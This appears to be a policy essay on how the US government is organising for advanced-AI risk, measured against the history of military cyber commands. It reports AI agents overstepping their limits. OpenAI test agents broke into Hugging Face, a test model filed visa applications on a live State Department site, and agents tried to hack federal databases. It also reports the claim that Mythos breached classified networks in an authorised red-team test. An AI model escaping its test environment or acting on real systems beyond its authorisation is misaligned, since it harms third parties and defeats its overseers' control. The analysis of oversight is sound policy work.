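On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, where the law allows. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the stated reason was that the old term no longer reflected what the technology could do. The government has therefore taken the naming step early, but the new name covers both a program that summarizes memos and one that might run a laboratory. The Joint Chiefs' adoption of "domain" in 2004 also had little effect until someone had the job and the power to act on it.

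Congress had already tried to assign part of the job. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon in a 2025 bill (U.S. Senate, 2025). The fiscal 2026 defense act kept the proposal but renamed the group the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would consist of "top brass." According to ETO, a Georgetown University group that tracks technology policy, the committee's tasks include writing policies for systems that approach artificial general intelligence and assessing adversaries' AI.

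The secretary of defense had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and it must meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any meeting. The committee may have met privately, and the January report should show whether it did, if Congress releases it.

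On the day of the renaming order, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on the companies' models. Signing was voluntary, and El Cronista reports that the accord seems to have no legal force.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials rather than a military unit. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter that gives the group 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation. The group had started work by 16 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so the report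 should be due around mid-February 2027. Nothing published by early October gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

The office that tests AI models for the government is much weaker than these announcements suggest. It is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent leader since.

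### A test of the classified networks

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. This sounded like a second Eligible Receiver, and social media users soon turned it into a story about an AI hacking the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that red teams had reportedly used the model in an authorized test. Shashank Joshi, the journalist whose Economist article had spread the remark, said readers should not take it literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

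IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no agency has publicly confirmed the claim. The dates, targets and briefing slides from Eligible Receiver eventually became public. The public evidence for the Mythos test is a senator's account of a private conversation, which is enough to justify concern but not to measure the danger.

The lesson of 1997 was that someone must have the authority to act on what a demonstration reveals. Kenneth Minihan could break into the networks of military headquarters but could not order anyone to fix them. Rudd can order repairs, at least to the military's networks, because Cyber Command directs their defense. Nobody had similar authority over the model. Warner cited the test to argue that companies should have to let the government test their most advanced models before release.

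A presidential order of 2 June had moved in that direction, though accounts differ on how far. IBTimes UK describes a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) describes a required 30-day government review before companies share new models with trusted partners, but says the order rejects an approval process like the one for medicines. Amy Robertson, an engineer at the defense contractor MITRE, thought 30 days might be enough to find some of the worst problems but not enough for defenders to prepare for them.

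The government did act quickly on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos and a related model. Anthropic disabled commercial access within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, citing Fortune, traces the order to Amazon's chief executive, although the order's timing suggests a response to the red team. He had told the Treasury secretary that Amazon researchers had got a similar model to describe restricted attack methods. So the government can restrain an AI company quickly if it has a suitable legal power. The power it used here was so broad that it also locked out Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests such models for safety.

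The comparison with Eligible Receiver also has a more basic flaw. The 1997 red team exposed weaknesses in particular networks, which their owners could fix. A capable model can look for weaknesses in any network, and fixing one weakness doesn't make the model less capable. No one can yet demonstrate transformative AI either, so officials have to imagine it. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior officials that recommends a response to the president. Such exercises help people rehearse decisions, but, like RAND's 1995 exercise about Iran, they are weak evidence of what will happen.

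### What counts as support now

The Pentagon's largest AI program is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its employees access to commercial models. Cameron Stanley, the department's top AI official, said in September that up to two million people used it each week, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used any AI before (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). Two captains lead the task force that promotes the platform and helps units streamline their work (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*).

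The military has not treated AI as just another support function, as it once treated cyber, and AI has none of the low status that network administrators had. If it did, Cyber Command would not have created a one-star post for AI or asked for money to spread its AI task forces across the command, as Breaking Defense (2026) reports. In April, former military leaders told Axios that the harder problem was how fast the command could put models to use (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

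A closer parallel is Arthur Cebrowski, the admiral who saw computers as a way to make the existing fleet more effective. An officer who sees AI this way will ask how soon units can have it, but has less reason to ask whether it will change what the units are for, or what happens if it escapes its operators' control. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the Pentagon could be very good at assessing such risks but had so far declined the responsibility, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava (*A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*).

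Maintenance still has low status, even though AI has made it more urgent. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, DISA's director, told DefenseScoop that attackers can now use AI to combine several seemingly minor flaws into a serious attack. He said the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists, had risen tenfold. In September 2026 he was still asking for networks to get the same upkeep as weapons, according to MeriTalk.

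AI companies also have a maintenance problem. Joshua Saxe, a former head of AI security at Meta, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry had known test models might break out but had not taken basic measures to prevent it. The people who could have taken those measures worked for companies racing to release products. Containment may have been neglected, much as patching was, because nobody notices when it succeeds.

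### Who is allowed to know

In 2009, a National Research Council committee criticized secrecy about cyberattack policy, not about the details of tools. CAISSI presents a similar problem. It has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. There is a case for withholding a test that would teach people to defeat a model's safeguards, or the NSA's findings about Mythos, which presumably describe holes in classified networks. The case for withholding whether a commercial product passed a safety test is weaker.

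The government held most of the secrets about network attack and outsiders had to guess, whereas AI companies know the most about their technology and officials are often among the outsiders. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that both the government and the public be able to see how far companies have automated their own research. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, says the group is considering ways to check companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

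Companies have also been more open about failures than the military was. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August, after a practice version of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them. Anthropic made this public within months, while the final report on Eligible Receiver took more than 23 years to appear. But voluntary disclosures cover only what a company notices and chooses to report.

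### Rivals with no common superior

Several offices now have a claim to responsibility for AI. CAISSI's officials have recently been answering informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Some critics fear this will politicize its findings, while others think it could bring it prominence and money. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, oversees the department's AI office and is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Defense.info's *Organizing for War-Winning AI* argues for combining AI with Cyber Command instead, and cites the codebreakers of the Second World War as a model.

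There is not yet a contest over AI like the one over the Air Force's cyber command, though one might help. The Air Force failed to win the cyber mission, but its attempt left Gates with a plan and a partly built staff.

Rivalry between companies and between countries is a bigger obstacle. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve AI more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. Stanley called slowing down "unilateral disarmament." Kupor argued that adversaries would keep going whatever the United States did. Each rival has a reason to move faster, and none can safely slow down alone. The services faced a milder version of this problem, but they all answered to the secretary of defense, who could give the job to a joint command. Nobody has that power over both the United States and China. Trump has some power over American companies,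 but he has ruled out federal AI regulation.

### Hugging Face and Buckshot Yankee

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Saxe told ChinaTalk that the episode unfolded over many weeks. OpenAI had detected a couple of earlier cases inside its own systems and thought it had fixed the problem. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems.

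The conditions that turned Buckshot Yankee into a command provide a way to judge how much reform to expect from this one.

| Condition | Buckshot Yankee, 2008 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was hit | The US military, including classified networks | A private company, after OpenAI's own systems |
| Who detected it | The NSA, not the task force responsible | Hugging Face, not the company running the agents |
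| Ready plan | A merger that officers had discussed for at least 20 months | Many proposals, none agreed |
| Existing owner | Two organizations under one headquarters | No agency with general authority over AI companies |
| Senior sponsor | Robert Gates, secretary of defense | None evident in July; Jay Clayton from October |
| Government response | An order creating Cyber Command after eight months | A task force after about three months, without known powers to compel companies |

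In both cases, somebody else noticed an intrusion that the responsible organization had missed. The cases differ most in their plans and owners. Gates had existing organizations to merge, but in July 2026 Trump had none to strengthen. CAISI could not have filled the role on its budget and without a permanent leader.

Hugging Face may not have been the main reason for the task force. Trump formed it after several incidents, including one in which agents tried to hack into federal databases, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The group took its firmest position after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms, saying that developers must report incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, it put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary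 practices for responding to incidents. Under its charter, the task force must still examine whether the law should require companies to report.

Solar Sunrise is therefore a better comparison than Buckshot Yankee. It alarmed officials when nobody was responsible for the problem, and it led to a small joint organization with limited powers. The Super Intelligence Force was created much faster than JTF-CND, but JTF-CND could at least direct the units that the services assigned to it.

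*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues for planning before the next crisis comes. Fist and colleagues would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, then give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work once they reach it. They warn that this will be impossible without preparation now. They are probably right, judging by 1997, when the Joint Staff had findings and no one to give them to.

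### Private, general and fast

The lessons above come from a government reorganizing its own forces, but the AI capability that matters most belongs to companies. A secretary of defense cannot reorganize a company by memo, the way Gates reorganized the forces under Strategic Command. *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, describes Pentagon agreements with seven firms to use their AI in classified work, including planning operations. Anthropic was absent because of a dispute with the department. At the Broadband Breakfast panel, Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast objected that AI companies decide who gets the strongest security tools. He wanted a public process like the one that developed in the 1990s for reporting software flaws. That process may be a more useful precedent than Cyber Command.

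Unlike cyberspace, AI is also not an arena. The task force's charter reportedly covers finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biological threats and the water supply. In 2008 Gordon England wrote that cyberspace did not belong to any one part of the Defense Department, and AI will extend beyond the department itself. Combining AI with Cyber Command could therefore solve only the military's share of the problem.

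The greatest difference may be speed. Fist and colleagues say AI's cybersecurity capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, the eight months between the discovery of agent.btz and the Gates memo would cover more than one doubling, and the twelve years after Eligible Receiver would cover almost 29. The trend probably won't last that long, but even if it slows sharply, a government that takes as long as the Pentagon did would be organizing for systems that companies had replaced years before. Danzig compares AI to the shift from feudalism to capitalism, which took two centuries, and thinks similar changes might now take less than ten years.

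### Reasons to go slowly

Some people who study these incidents think officials are right not to rush. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting anyone, and that companies could have prevented them by following years-old cybersecurity standards. The Pentagon's experience supports this, since most of the 1998 break-ins that Air Force investigators examined also came from neglected basics. But Thallam's explanation of how the agents got the opportunity is less reassuring about what they did with it.

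Skeptics can also point to many predicted disasters that have not happened, including the "cyber Pearl Harbor," and to the widely shared version of the Mythos story, which was false. Companies may gain attention by warning about their own products. A writer in Small Wars Journal argues that AGI may never arrive, or may take decades, and that this would matter little to military planners because wars depend on mass. Ukraine, despite its damaged economy, already builds eight million drones a year. This may be sound advice on drones, but it does not address risks outside the battlefield.

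The record of cyber operations supports the skeptics less than it appears to. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks the main limit was a shortage of experts, and that AI will ease it. If so, the skeptics could be wrong about the next five years even if they were right about the past twenty.

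Acting too quickly also has risks. Fist and colleagues, who favor preparing, are not certain that slowing AI research would do more good than harm, especially if the government regulates badly. Daniel Castro, who runs a technology policy think tank, worries that a later administration could turn the June order's review process into a system for approving models.

A separate objection is to treating AI as a military problem at all. Stanley's phrase about disarmament, for example, turns a question about safety into one about defeat. Mitre pointed out that a government project to build AGI first, modeled on the Manhattan Project, might spur China to race and make the world less stable, though he thought a moratorium could let another country get ahead. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human ability within about a decade and argues that conventional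 military frameworks cannot contain it. Libicki's criticism of "domain" applies more strongly to AI than to cyberspace, because officers who borrowed ideas from the sea and air could at least think of cyberspace as a place, and AI is not one.

Incident reporting does not depend on settling these arguments. Thallam thinks Congress could plausibly require it, even though he blames the recent failures on ordinary carelessness. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stronger rules, sees signs that a requirement might win enough votes in the Congress that meets in January to survive a presidential veto. JTF-CND's common definitions for intrusion reports did something similar for the services.
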